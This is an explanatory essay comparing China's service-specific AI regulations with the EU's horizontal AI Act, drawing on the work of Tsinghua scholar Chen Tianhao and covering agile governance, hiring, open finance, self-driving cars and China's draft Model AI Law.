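# Chen Tianhao's comparison of Chinese and EU approaches to AI regulation

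## China's rules for particular AI services and the EU's general AI Act

China and the European Union both have binding law on artificial intelligence. Since 2022, China has introduced a series of measures, each covering one kind of AI service, such as recommendation feeds, deepfake tools or chatbots. The EU instead passed a single law in 2024, the AI Act, which covers nearly every use of AI. Chen Tianhao, a Chinese scholar of public law who trained in China and France, works on AI legislation and EU law.

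Chen is a tenured associate professor at Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management in Beijing. Chen's university profile lists two law degrees from Southwest University of Political Science and Law in China, a master's from Strasbourg and a 2017 doctorate in public law from Bordeaux. Much of Chen's research concerns French administrative law, especially contracts between public bodies and private firms. A 2016 article in a French law journal traces the French "genes" of the Chinese law on such contracts. More recently, Chen has co-written papers on open financial data (2023) and self-driving cars (2025), and helped draft versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the Model AI Law, a proposal by Chinese scholars with no legal force. No title on the university's list compares the Chinese measures with the AI Act as a whole, so the evidence for Chen's view of the two designs comes mostly from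 that narrower work.

Targeted rules, also called vertical regulation, are separate legal measures that each cover one kind of AI technology, service or sector. A horizontal law is a single law that covers AI across technologies and sectors. Either design can include risk-based regulation, in which duties grow stricter as the expected harm from a use or model rises. In *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) argued that the AI Act leans horizontal and the Chinese measures lean vertical, though neither approach is purely one or the other. They wrote before the AI Act passed, but the description still fits.

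### Three Chinese measures

The Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, in force since 1 March 2022, govern the algorithms that decide what people see, what they pay and which jobs they get on internet platforms. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan name the spread of information, price discrimination and the workloads of delivery drivers as the concerns behind them. The Provisions apply to anyone who uses such algorithms to offer an internet information service in mainland China. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the English translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), requires providers to promote "mainstream value orientations" and curb harmful information (Article 6), and bars them from designing algorithms that lead users into addiction (Article 8). Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations (Article 17) and protect the pay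 and rest of workers dispatched by algorithm (Article 20). They may not use a customer's habits to set unreasonably different prices (Article 21). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates enforcement with the authorities for telecommunications, public security and market regulation. Fines under the Provisions themselves are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, though the authorities can also order a service to stop updating.

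Article 24 requires a provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch, along with a self-assessment. Later measures reuse this filing requirement. Article 23 requires regulators to grade providers by the same influence on opinion, and also by number of users, type of content and importance of the data. So the Chinese rules include risk-based regulation, but they give heavy weight to influence over the public when measuring risk.

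The second measure, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, responds to deepfakes and other false content and has been in force since 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The Provisions bind more parties than the recommendation rules do: service providers, the firms that give them technical support, users, and app stores, which must check a service's filing and security assessment. In the English text on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require providers to verify users' real identities (Article 9) and review users' inputs and the outputs (Article 10). If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt the user to notify the person depicted and get their separate consent (Article 14). Content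 that could mislead the public must carry a conspicuous label (Article 17), which nobody may remove (Article 18). The CAC again coordinates, with the telecommunications and public security authorities.

Chinese regulators adopted the deep synthesis Provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Provisions covered chatbots from the start because their definition of deep synthesis included question-and-answer text. Regulators still wrote a further measure within eight months. Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and of journalism, say it aims to reduce the risks of public-facing generative AI, particularly risks to the safety and security of information content.

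That third measure is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven bodies led by the CAC issued and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They bind providers that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. Their main novelty is that they also regulate how the model is made. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), training data and underlying models must have lawful sources (Article 7), and providers must take steps against discrimination when they choose data and design algorithms (Article 4). Providers are responsible for output as producers of online content (Article 9). If illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities (Article 14). Article 12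 refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions for labelling, and Article 17 refers to the recommendation rules for filing, so a single chatbot can fall under all three measures.

All three measures apply across economic sectors. A bank, a clinic and a games company that each offer the public a chatbot have the same basic duties under the Interim Measures. China also has sector rules. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses autonomous driving and financial AI as case studies of how pilot projects become national standards. The algorithm filing system applies across all three measures, which is why O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan call it a horizontal element in a vertical system.

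### What China has added since 2023

Regulators have continued this approach. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a review of developments up to spring 2026, describes September 2025 labelling measures that require synthetic content to carry both a label people can see or hear and an implicit one for tracing. It also covers an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, which put AI into a national statute for the first time. The amendment supports AI research and calls for ethics guidelines and stronger risk assessment. It is horizontal in form but far from a general AI law.

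Two more measures followed in 2026. On 20 March several regulators issued ethics review measures. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these require organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and some activities that affect behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. On 10 April the CAC and four other bodies responded to a new kind of product, the AI companion, by publishing rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July. Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that the rules cover services for the public that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction.

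Enforcement has mostly concerned content. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported in September that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps. The stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors. These totals are the CAC's own and don't show how much unlawful content remained. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes tighter enforcement, which it attributes to the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

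### How the AI Act sorts AI

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It classifies AI systems first by their intended use and divides most duties between the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it for work.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring and certain uses of biometrics. The next tier is high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside check under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and pass a conformity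 assessment before sale.

Article 50 adds transparency duties. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, identifies the main cases as chatbots, which pose a risk of impersonation or deceit, and synthetic audio, images, video or text, which must be marked as artificial. Most other uses of AI face few or no duties under the Act.

Generative AI fitted the Act's classification by purpose poorly, because the same model can write a poem and rank job applicants. The first draft of the Act had no rules for such general-purpose models, but the final text has a chapter on them. Article 53 requires providers to document the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds requirements for testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models that pose what the Act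 calls systemic risk. These rules apply to a particular technology, much as the Chinese measures do.

The Act applies in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement of the latter from 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In July 2026, days before the first of these deadlines, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the preamble, it did so because the technical standards and the national bodies that were to check compliance were behind schedule.

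The same amendment also tightened parts of the Act. It added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The EU moved machinery from the main high-risk regime to the machinery law, where equivalent AI requirements are to follow. The preamble describes this as a move to "a sectoral approach".

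### One model, two uses

Suppose a company develops a model and uses it to offer the public a chatbot that makes videos. Later, an employer runs the same model on its own servers to screen job applicants. The main provisions for each case follow.

| Use | China | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public video chatbot | Interim Measures, Arts. 4, 7, 9, 12, 14, 17; Deep Synthesis Provisions, Arts. 9, 10, 14, 16–19; labelling measures of 2025 | Arts. 5(1)(ba) and (bb), 50(1) and (2), 53; Art. 55 if the model poses systemic risk |
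| In-house screening of applicants | None of the three measures; general data protection law | Art. 6(2) and Annex III; Arts. 16, 25(1)(c) and 26, from 2 December 2027 |

The Chinese rules and the AI Act overlap a good deal in how they treat the public chatbot. Both require marks on synthetic video and put duties on the model's developer. But only the Chinese rules make the company answer for the lawfulness of what the chatbot produces and require it to know who its users are.

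If a user asks for a video with a colleague's face in it, a company in China must prompt the user to get the colleague's consent, whatever the video shows. The EU's new ban covers only intimate or sexual depictions, but it requires more of the company in those cases. A company may not offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material unless it has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this.

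The Chinese measures leave a gap in the hiring case. Article 2 of the Interim Measures excludes enterprises that use generative AI without providing it to the public, so the duty in Article 4 to prevent discrimination by sex, age or ethnicity does not apply to the employer's in-house system. If the employer's staff pasted applications into the company's public chatbot instead, Article 4 would still apply to that service. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the recommendation rules cover internet information services, which do not include a private ranking of applicants. Article 20 of the recommendation rules protects workers whom a platform dispatches, but not job applicants. An earlier draft of those rules had barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but Toner and colleagues record that the final version dropped the phrase.

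Despite this gap in the AI rules, China's Personal Information Protection Law still governs applicants' data, and its Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. The 2026 ethics review measures might apply to the developer of a hiring tool, but it is much less clear whether they apply to an employer that only runs a finished model.

The AI Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use in Annex III. Article 25(1)(c), in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, treats anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system to a high-risk one as the provider of a high-risk system. An employer that used such a system only to sort applications would therefore have all the provider duties in Article 16, including a quality management system, a conformity assessment and registration. The company that made the model must help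 with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

As a deployer, the employer must also assign competent people to oversee the system (Article 26(2)), keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26(6)), and tell applicants that it is using the system on them (Article 26(11)). The employer would probably not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, since Article 27 mainly covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services.

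None of these hiring duties applies yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the uses with a later deadline. Under the amended Article 111, a private employer that puts its system into service before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the system's design. So in December 2026, the AI Act gives an applicant in the EU no more right to be told about the screening than the three measures give an applicant in China. The EU duty is already law and has a starting date, whereas Chinese regulators would have to extend an existing measure or write a new one to create such a duty.

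## Strengths and weaknesses of each approach: Chen on financial data and self-driving cars

In the hiring example, China has a gap in its rules, while the EU has a rule that doesn't apply yet. Which fault is worse depends on how fast AI changes and how much one trusts officials to act in time and within their powers.

Chen's two co-written articles, on open finance data and self-driving cars, are the most relevant here, since the interviews that Tsinghua University lists for Chen from 2023 to 2025 are about research ethics, telecom fraud and public-order law. The articles' titles show which problems Chen chose and how Chen framed them, but not what Chen concluded. The arguments below therefore come from the other scholars named with them, or follow from the laws themselves.

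### Xue Lan's case for agile governance

Agile governance means regulating in small steps that officials revise often as a technology and its effects become clearer. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, helped develop the idea in China. Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, so this is partly an insider's defence of Chinese policy. The institute's website has a profile of Chen (Tsinghua University, *CHEN Tianhao*), but that doesn't mean Chen shares Xue's views.

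In *Agile Governance*, a podcast interview recorded in Dalian in 2026, Kuo asked Xue what agile governance means. Xue said that officials normally make rules by studying the evidence, trying to leave no gaps, consulting experts and companies, and going through formal review. Xue argued that AI has changed by the time they finish, so regulators have to accept incomplete rules: "You can't be comprehensive. You can't be accurate on everything." Xue added that they also have to stop treating companies as opponents in a game of cat and mouse. Kuo's outline of the interview adds light-touch tools as a third element.

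The Interim Measures for generative AI are a good example of the speed Xue has in mind. As DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) notes, the government drafted them, revised them significantly and put them into force relatively quickly. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, and the final text took effect that August. The draft would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final text requires only that they take effective steps to improve the data, and it sets no three-month limit.

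Yao Xu of Fudan University makes a related argument in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao favours "moving fast in small steps" because the broader effects of something new may take about ten years to become visible. This seems a better argument for small steps than for fast ones. If nobody can see the effects for a decade, regulators who act in the first year are guessing too, but a bad guess is easier to undo in a short measure on one service than in a law of 113 articles.

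Xue's argument is also a better case for rules that are easy to change than for separate rules for each technology. A horizontal law can put its details in annexes that officials update. Article 7 of the AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas the list already covers.

### Open finance data

CGAP's *Open Finance Oversight and Supervision* explains that open finance lets consumers and businesses share their financial data securely across providers. For example, a shop owner without property to pledge might apply to an online lender. With the owner's permission, the lender gets two years of account records from the owner's bank through a programming interface. The lender's model then uses the records to estimate whether the owner will repay.

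The owner may get a loan that the bank would have refused. But two companies now hold the records, or three if the lender uses an outside supplier. If the records leak or the model makes a mistake, the owner may struggle to find out who is responsible. Two sets of rules also apply, one for finance and one for personal data, usually under different regulators.

According to Xu Ke's 2019 article on the regulation of open banking, *开放银行的制度构造与监管回应*, Chinese banks began opening their interfaces before there were legal rules for open banking. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank launched an open interface in July 2018, and two larger rivals announced similar plans or products within two months. The EU had started with legislation, using its second Payment Services Directive to oblige banks to open their payment interfaces to outside firms. Xu Ke argues for equal treatment of the parties, nudges instead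 of compulsion, and supervision that relies on technology, and does not recommend copying the EU requirement.

Agile supervision is understandable in a field like this because products change faster than laws, and officials learn what can go wrong mainly by watching firms try things. In December 2019, China's central bank began a fintech pilot in Beijing modeled on a regulatory sandbox, in which firms test a product on real customers under close supervision.

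CGAP, a development organisation that works on access to finance, is more cautious, arguing in its paper that an open finance system needs supervision from the start. China's experience gives some support to this view. *Wait and See or Whack a Mole* (2022) looks for lessons in a decade of Chinese internet finance, and the worst episode of that decade was peer-to-peer lending. Thousands of platforms opened with hardly any rules. Regulators issued the first dedicated measures in August 2016, after a huge fraud at the platform Ezubao, and by November 2020 they reported that no platforms were left. Officials had waited for years and then shut the industry down, which few would call agile governance. The episode shows how much light supervision depends on somebody acting early.

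The title of Chen and Xu Wei's 2023 article, "Regulating Agile Supervision: Regulatory Challenges and Improvement Paths for Open Finance Data", suggests a different emphasis from Xue's. Xue presents agility as the cure for slow regulation, whereas Chen and Xu Wei seem to see agile supervision as something to regulate. That would fit Chen's wider work, which includes a 2024 article on how a proactive government can accept supervision by the courts.

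Such a concern is well founded under Chinese public law. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to people's duties or reduce their rights without a basis in a statute or a State Council act. A pilot that suspends part of a statute needs authorisation from the national legislature. Ordinary fintech pilots avoid this problem if they stay within existing statutes, but it is less clear whether they do when officials promise participants lenient treatment.

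The limits on court review are a bigger problem. A company can't sue to strike down a ministry's rule, only to challenge a decision that applies it, and the courts don't hear cases about non-binding guidance. Agile regulators like guidance, informal talks and pilots because they are quick. A bank that receives "advice" from its supervisor will usually follow it, so the advice works much like an order but without an order's legal safeguards. Pilots may also be unfair, since a firm outside one may face stricter rules than a competitor inside it with the same product.

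Regulators could publish the criteria for joining a pilot, set an end date, explain in writing why they extend or stop it, and let firms go to court over guidance they can't realistically refuse. These sensible limits would each slow regulators down somewhat, but they wouldn't require the kind of complete rulebook that Xue thinks regulators can't write.

### Self-driving cars

Chen and Liu Yuchen's 2025 article "How to Govern Autonomous Driving?" has a subtitle that lists the technology's functions, its ethical problems and its governance, in that order. A self-driving system uses cameras and other sensors to detect what is around the car, predicts how those objects will move, plans a path, and steers and brakes. The more of this the system does, the less sense it makes to apply rules written for a human driver.

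On this last point, Wan (2025) argues in *Regulatory Challenges and Legal Responses to Autonomous Driving* that automation replaces the driver, around whom the existing legal framework is built. Wan adds that the mix of human and automated traffic makes it harder to decide which cars to allow on the road, who is liable, and how to protect safety and privacy. If an automated car runs a red light, for instance, fining the person in the driver's seat may punish someone who did nothing wrong.

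Some of the ethical problems concern how a car should divide risk between its passengers and other people. China's science ministry issued an ethics guideline for the research and development of driving automation on 23 July 2025. Wang Manxi and Liu Yin (2025) report in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* that the guideline puts the safety of life first and sets different norms for different types of system.

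Chen had already discussed with the magazine *Caixin Weekly* in June 2023 how to improve ethics review on the basis of responsible innovation, and had explained ten government departments' trial measures on ethics review to *Legal Daily* that November. Those measures are horizontal because they cover science and technology generally. They require an extra expert review for highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, which could well include self-driving systems.

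Agile methods are particularly weak at regulating self-driving cars. *Generation and Governance of Ethical Risks in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 article, argues that putting the technology on public roads turns society into its laboratory, whether or not people agreed to this. It traces the risks to late regulation, misleading marketing and conflicts over permission to use the road. The article argues that regulatory sandboxes work poorly for real traffic and that adaptive governance, which is closely related to agile governance, gives too little attention to ethics. It proposes involving the people the technology affects and judging trials by public acceptance as well as technical results.

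This is a serious objection to Xue's second element. Regulators and companies may work well as partners, but a pedestrian hit by a test car never agreed to be part of it. Xue could correctly reply that officials can't learn how these cars behave in real traffic without testing them there, but that doesn't settle who should bear the risks of the tests.

Chinese courts are now answering part of that question. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes, 24 articles that include rules for dividing fault among drivers, vehicle manufacturers and AI system providers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). The guidelines also cover face-swapping and algorithmic price discrimination, so they overlap with several of the targeted rules. A 2024 article that Chen co-wrote on China's emerging industries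 calls the court a "policy information discoverer" in its title. Officials can learn from lawsuits where the rules fall short, but only after somebody has been hurt.

Neither of Chen's two titles mentions European law, and the AI Act would be an awkward comparison for cars anyway. Article 2(2) exempts vehicles under the EU's type-approval laws from the Act's main high-risk duties. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules under those vehicle laws. The EU therefore also governs self-driving cars mainly through sector rules. The success or failure of Chinese policy on cars would be little evidence of whether targeted rules work better than a horizontal law.

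### How well targeted rules work

The clearest advantage of targeted rules is that they can address the problems of a particular use. A rule for delivery platforms can deal with riders' rest, and a rule for face-editing tools can require the consent of the person in the picture. A general duty to manage risk leaves companies to work out these requirements themselves. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay on Chinese AI legislation in a Hong Kong journal, argues that people who call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation treat AI as a single kind of object, and so miss differences in its stage of development, abilities and setting. It also warns against building a law around a list of risks. The first argument is stronger against a vague general statute than against the AI Act, which sorts systems by use because the same technique can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

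Critics call targeted rules reactive because officials write them after a product has spread. AI companions are an example. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls them a new mass phenomenon, and China's rules for them took effect only in July 2026. The deep synthesis rules are a counterexample, since regulators finished them just before ChatGPT appeared. Defenders can also reasonably reply that the AI Act's drafters tried to plan ahead, yet their first version, from 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models.

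Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, an article on what China can learn from the EU, find five faults in Chinese AI legislation: unclear aims, an incomplete set of laws, uncertainty over which body regulates what, rigid methods and poorly defined scope. (This Xu Wei, who works in Chongqing, is not the co-author of Chen's with the same romanised name.) The complaint about rigid methods is surprising, because flexibility is supposed to be the main attraction of the Chinese approach. Xu and Zhang want rules that adjust to the setting in which people use AI, so that regulators do neither too much nor too little. They would combine general provisions with specific ones and set clear safety limits, so that an ever wider idea of security doesn't hold back industry.

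Another concern is official discretion. *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the Communist Party wants both economic growth and social stability, and that the government steps in when companies or their products challenge Party control. Several of the rules make this easy because they use terms with no fixed meaning, such as "mainstream value orientations" and the power to shape public opinion that triggers the filing duty. A company can therefore follow the written rules carefully and still not know whether the government will step in.

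Past enforcement supports the concern. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company, days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York. Neither case was about AI rules, but the CAC also leads the enforcement of those. Kuo asked Xue whether the 2021 crackdown was a failure of agile governance or a different kind of agility. It may have been both, since officials who can relax a rule quickly can usually tighten it quickly too.

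Ling and Ma (2025), both at Peking University, offer a friendlier description in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, which compares regulatory models. They call the EU's model paternalistic control, with strict rules to protect fundamental rights, and the American one a night watchman that leaves room for innovation. They see regulation in China and Britain as a partnership. That description fits the 2023 revision of the generative AI rules, but it fits Ant and Didi much less well, because a regulator that can stop a company's business at any time is not an equal partner.

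Enforcement also looks uneven across subjects. The CAC reported removing millions of posts in its 2026 campaign, but it offers no comparable totals for the workers or customers that the recommendation rules protect. This may be partly because removed posts are easier to count, but it also fits the priorities of a regulator whose main job is online content.

### What the AI Act's breadth costs

The AI Act is strongest, and the Chinese measures weakest, in uses that no regulator has singled out as a scandal, such as AI at work. In *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价*, an assessment of the Act, the German labour lawyer Däubler (2024) points out that its bans may cover systems that give employees social scores or analyse their emotions. The Act also requires employers to train staff in using AI. Employees in China have to look for similar protection in data protection or labour law.

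The Act is also meant to make compliance predictable. A company can read the list of high-risk uses before it builds anything and know roughly what evidence it will need. People affected by a system can complain to a national authority (Article 85), and they can demand an explanation of many high-risk decisions from the organisation that made them (Article 86). The Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms also give individuals some rights, such as switching off personalised feeds, but each applies only within the measure that grants it.

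Däubler doubts that small firms can manage the burden of compliance, and expects vague provisions to cause problems in practice. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros to verify compliance. But a supporting study estimated that a firm with no quality management system would pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up. A start-up with one product can't spread that cost over many products as a large company can. The Act gives small firms priority in sandboxes, lower caps on fines, and, for the very smallest, simplified quality systems. These measures help, but a firm still has to work out whether its product is high-risk.

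*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, an essay from a 2025 project on law, technology and economics, attacks the design of the EU's AI Act. It argues that AI develops abilities nobody can predict, while the EU drafts rules as if technology advanced in a straight line. Xue's diagnosis is similar. The Act's defenders can point to the Commission's power to update the high-risk list, and to the chapter on general-purpose models that lawmakers added before the Act passed. But the Commission can only update the list within eight existing areas, so an update won't help if the next problem falls outside them.

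The EU's rules have also become less predictable. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that the Commission announced in autumn 2025 that it would revise the Act before it was fully in force. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the move, and groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now feared losing protections they had worked hard to win. The amendment was law by July 2026. The EU can therefore revise a horizontal law in under a year when it wants to, which weakens one argument for targeted rules. The amendment also meant that companies that prepared early for August 2026 spent money more than a year before their competitors had to.

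## The Model AI Law and the question of convergence

The Model AI Law would give China a horizontal law of its own. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institute, leads the drafting group, which published version 1.0 in August 2023. Chen helped draft the next two versions. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) came out in April 2024, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, followed in June 2025. Both are on Zenodo, a public research archive.

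MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0 of the Model AI Law came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and that some of them advise the government on AI legislation. Version 3.0 lists 30 authors in roughly alphabetical order after Zhou, so Chen's third place does not show which parts Chen wrote. Chen's name on the draft suggests support for the project, but not for any particular clause.

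### What the Model AI Law would require

The law would cover research and development as well as the provision and use of AI. Version 1.0, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), also covers activities abroad that may affect China's national security, public interests or the rights of its people and organisations (Article 2). The AI Act applies abroad too, but it excludes most research and testing done before a product goes on the market. Because the Chinese law would cover the use of AI, an employer in the hiring case that screens applicants on its own servers would have a general duty not to treat people differently without good reason (Article 8).

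The draft's main device is a negative list of AI activities that need a permit, with lighter duties for activities off the list. Zhou explains the version 2.0 rules in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays by eight authors on whether China needs an AI law. Anyone who wants to develop or provide AI on the list must get a permit first. Providers of AI off the list have to file with the regulator only once their service passes a certain number of users, and companies that only do research and development don't have to file at all. This relaxed version 1.0, which had required filing for off-list products and services in general.

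Zhou says the drafters avoided risk tiers because AI changes quickly, and unclear tiers would leave companies unsure what to expect and raise their costs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the list isn't in the law. Under Article 23 of version 1.0, the regulator writes and periodically updates it. Companies would learn less from that statute about which uses are restricted than they do from Annex III of the AI Act today. They would know once the regulator published the list, but the regulator could then lengthen it without the legislature's approval.

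If the list included AI that diagnoses disease, version 1.0 would require a company to submit a security assessment along with evidence of its quality management, data security and ethics review. The regulator would check the papers within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting them, with one possible extension of 10 days. If the company later offered the tool to a different group of patients in a way that changed the risk, it would have to apply again (Article 29). It would also need to be a legal person established in mainland China, with a Chinese citizen in charge (Article 25).

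The AI Act has no such nationality rule, but a foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU. Many medical AI products need an outside check before sale, while providers of most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. A permit is a stronger control than self-assessment because the state decides in advance whether to grant it and can suspend or revoke it after repeated incidents.

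Zhou also wants a single national AI authority, to avoid having too many agencies in charge of one thing, which a Chinese idiom calls "nine dragons governing the waters." The EU divides the work between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Version 1.0 made its proposed National AI Office responsible for both the development and management of AI (Article 12). The same body would then have to promote the industry and police it, a combination known to produce lenient regulators.

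The Model AI Law and the EU's AI Act are most alike in the duties of developers and providers. Both require testing, records that help trace a fault, reports of serious incidents, and notice to people who are dealing with a machine. They differ on who has the right to an explanation. Version 1.0 of the Model AI Law gives this right to AI users (Article 36), and on a natural reading the user of a hiring tool is the employer. Article 86 of the AI Act gives it to the person affected by the decision, who in hiring would be the job applicant.

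The Model AI Law's support for innovation goes well beyond the EU's sandboxes and relief for small firms. Zhou lists public computing power, shared databases, government purchasing and tax credits for companies that invest in safety. Version 2.0 also proposes special AI zones, where cities would have more freedom to govern AI. The drafters want statutory licences and fair-use rules that make it easier to use copyrighted works as training data. The AI Act instead requires model providers to have a policy for respecting copyright, including owners' opt-outs.

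Under certain conditions, Version 2.0 would reduce or remove liability for people who offer AI free and as open source, and would excuse those who had carefully fulfilled their duties. The AI Act also lightens some duties for open-source developers, but leaves compensation for harm to other laws.

Version 3.0 keeps the negative list and adds a "safe harbor" for generative AI, which protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Zhou and colleagues present it as a way to balance innovation with accountability where it is hard to prove what caused the harm or who was responsible. It would soften the Interim Measures, which currently treat a chatbot's provider as the producer of its output. The new version also protects whistleblowers, adds rights for end users, and gives small firms more help through tax incentives and outside evaluation services. It adds a check on whether new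 and existing rules still suit the technology, which comes close to writing agile governance into law.

The fact that China and the EU face similar problems explains most of the overlap between the Model AI Law and the AI Act at least as well as copying does, although version 3.0's drafters could easily have studied the Act, which Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University had translated into Chinese in 2024. Zhou credits Chinese experience and global trends in general, and attributes no provision to the Act. The negative list has an obvious domestic model in China's rules on foreign investment, which have used such lists since 2013. The criteria for the list in version 1.0, which include AI's importance to the economy and the harm if somebody attacks or misuses it, closely follow Article 21 of China's 2021 Data Security Law.

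### The Scholars' Draft

A rival group, led by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, has been more open about learning from Europe. Its draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), is usually called the Scholars' Draft. It was published a month before version 2.0 and also has no legal force.

The Scholars' Draft has a category of "critical AI" instead of a negative list. Zhang's essay in the 2024 collection defines this as AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of ability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies. This approach is much closer to the AI Act, which also regulates high-risk uses and sets special rules for the most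 capable models.

The draft has a chapter on users' rights. Article 35 would let anyone whose interests AI may significantly affect ask for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have it made again with a human involved. That wording would cover the job applicant. The draft also sets special rules for nine areas, including courts, medicine, biometrics and self-driving cars, so it is a horizontal law with targeted rules.

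Two of its drafters refer to the EU directly in the same collection. Cheng Ying notes that most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI, and wants a Chinese law to concentrate its duties similarly. Yang Jianjun says future Chinese legislation should pay close attention to the EU's strict controls on facial recognition in public places. Yang also wants to stop the use of AI for social scoring and for emotion recognition at work and in education, similar to several of the bans in Article 5.

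### Chen on codes and legal traditions

Tsinghua University's list of Chen's publications has one article about bringing scattered rules into a single text, "The Codification of French Administrative Law: Origins, Explorations, and Lessons" (2021). French administrative law grew largely out of court decisions, and France has since gathered much of it into codes. Chen translated one of these, the French Code of Administrative Justice, into Chinese in 2018. In 2021, the year the article appeared, China's legislature put a possible code of basic administrative law on its agenda for study. But the article is about administrative law in general, and it would be a stretch to read it as an argument for an AI code or for making Chinese AI law more like the EU's.

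Chen has no listed work on convergence. The closest statement on a general AI law is the summary of version 3.0, which all the authors issued jointly. It describes a shift "from sectoral or reactive regulation" to a more comprehensive and forward-looking law.

Legal tradition probably explains less of the difference than one might expect. China and most EU countries both rely mainly on written statutes, and China has borrowed from continental European law for over a century. The bigger difference is that the AI Act builds on EU product-safety law, while the Chinese measures came out of internet regulation. Yao Xu, in the interview with Southern People Weekly, adds a constitutional reason: the EU needs clear common rules because its member states could otherwise set different ones. China's central government has less of that problem and often encourages local differences as experiments.

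### Where China's general AI law stands

China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in its 2023 plan that it was preparing to submit a draft to the national legislature. Three years later, no official draft had appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026).
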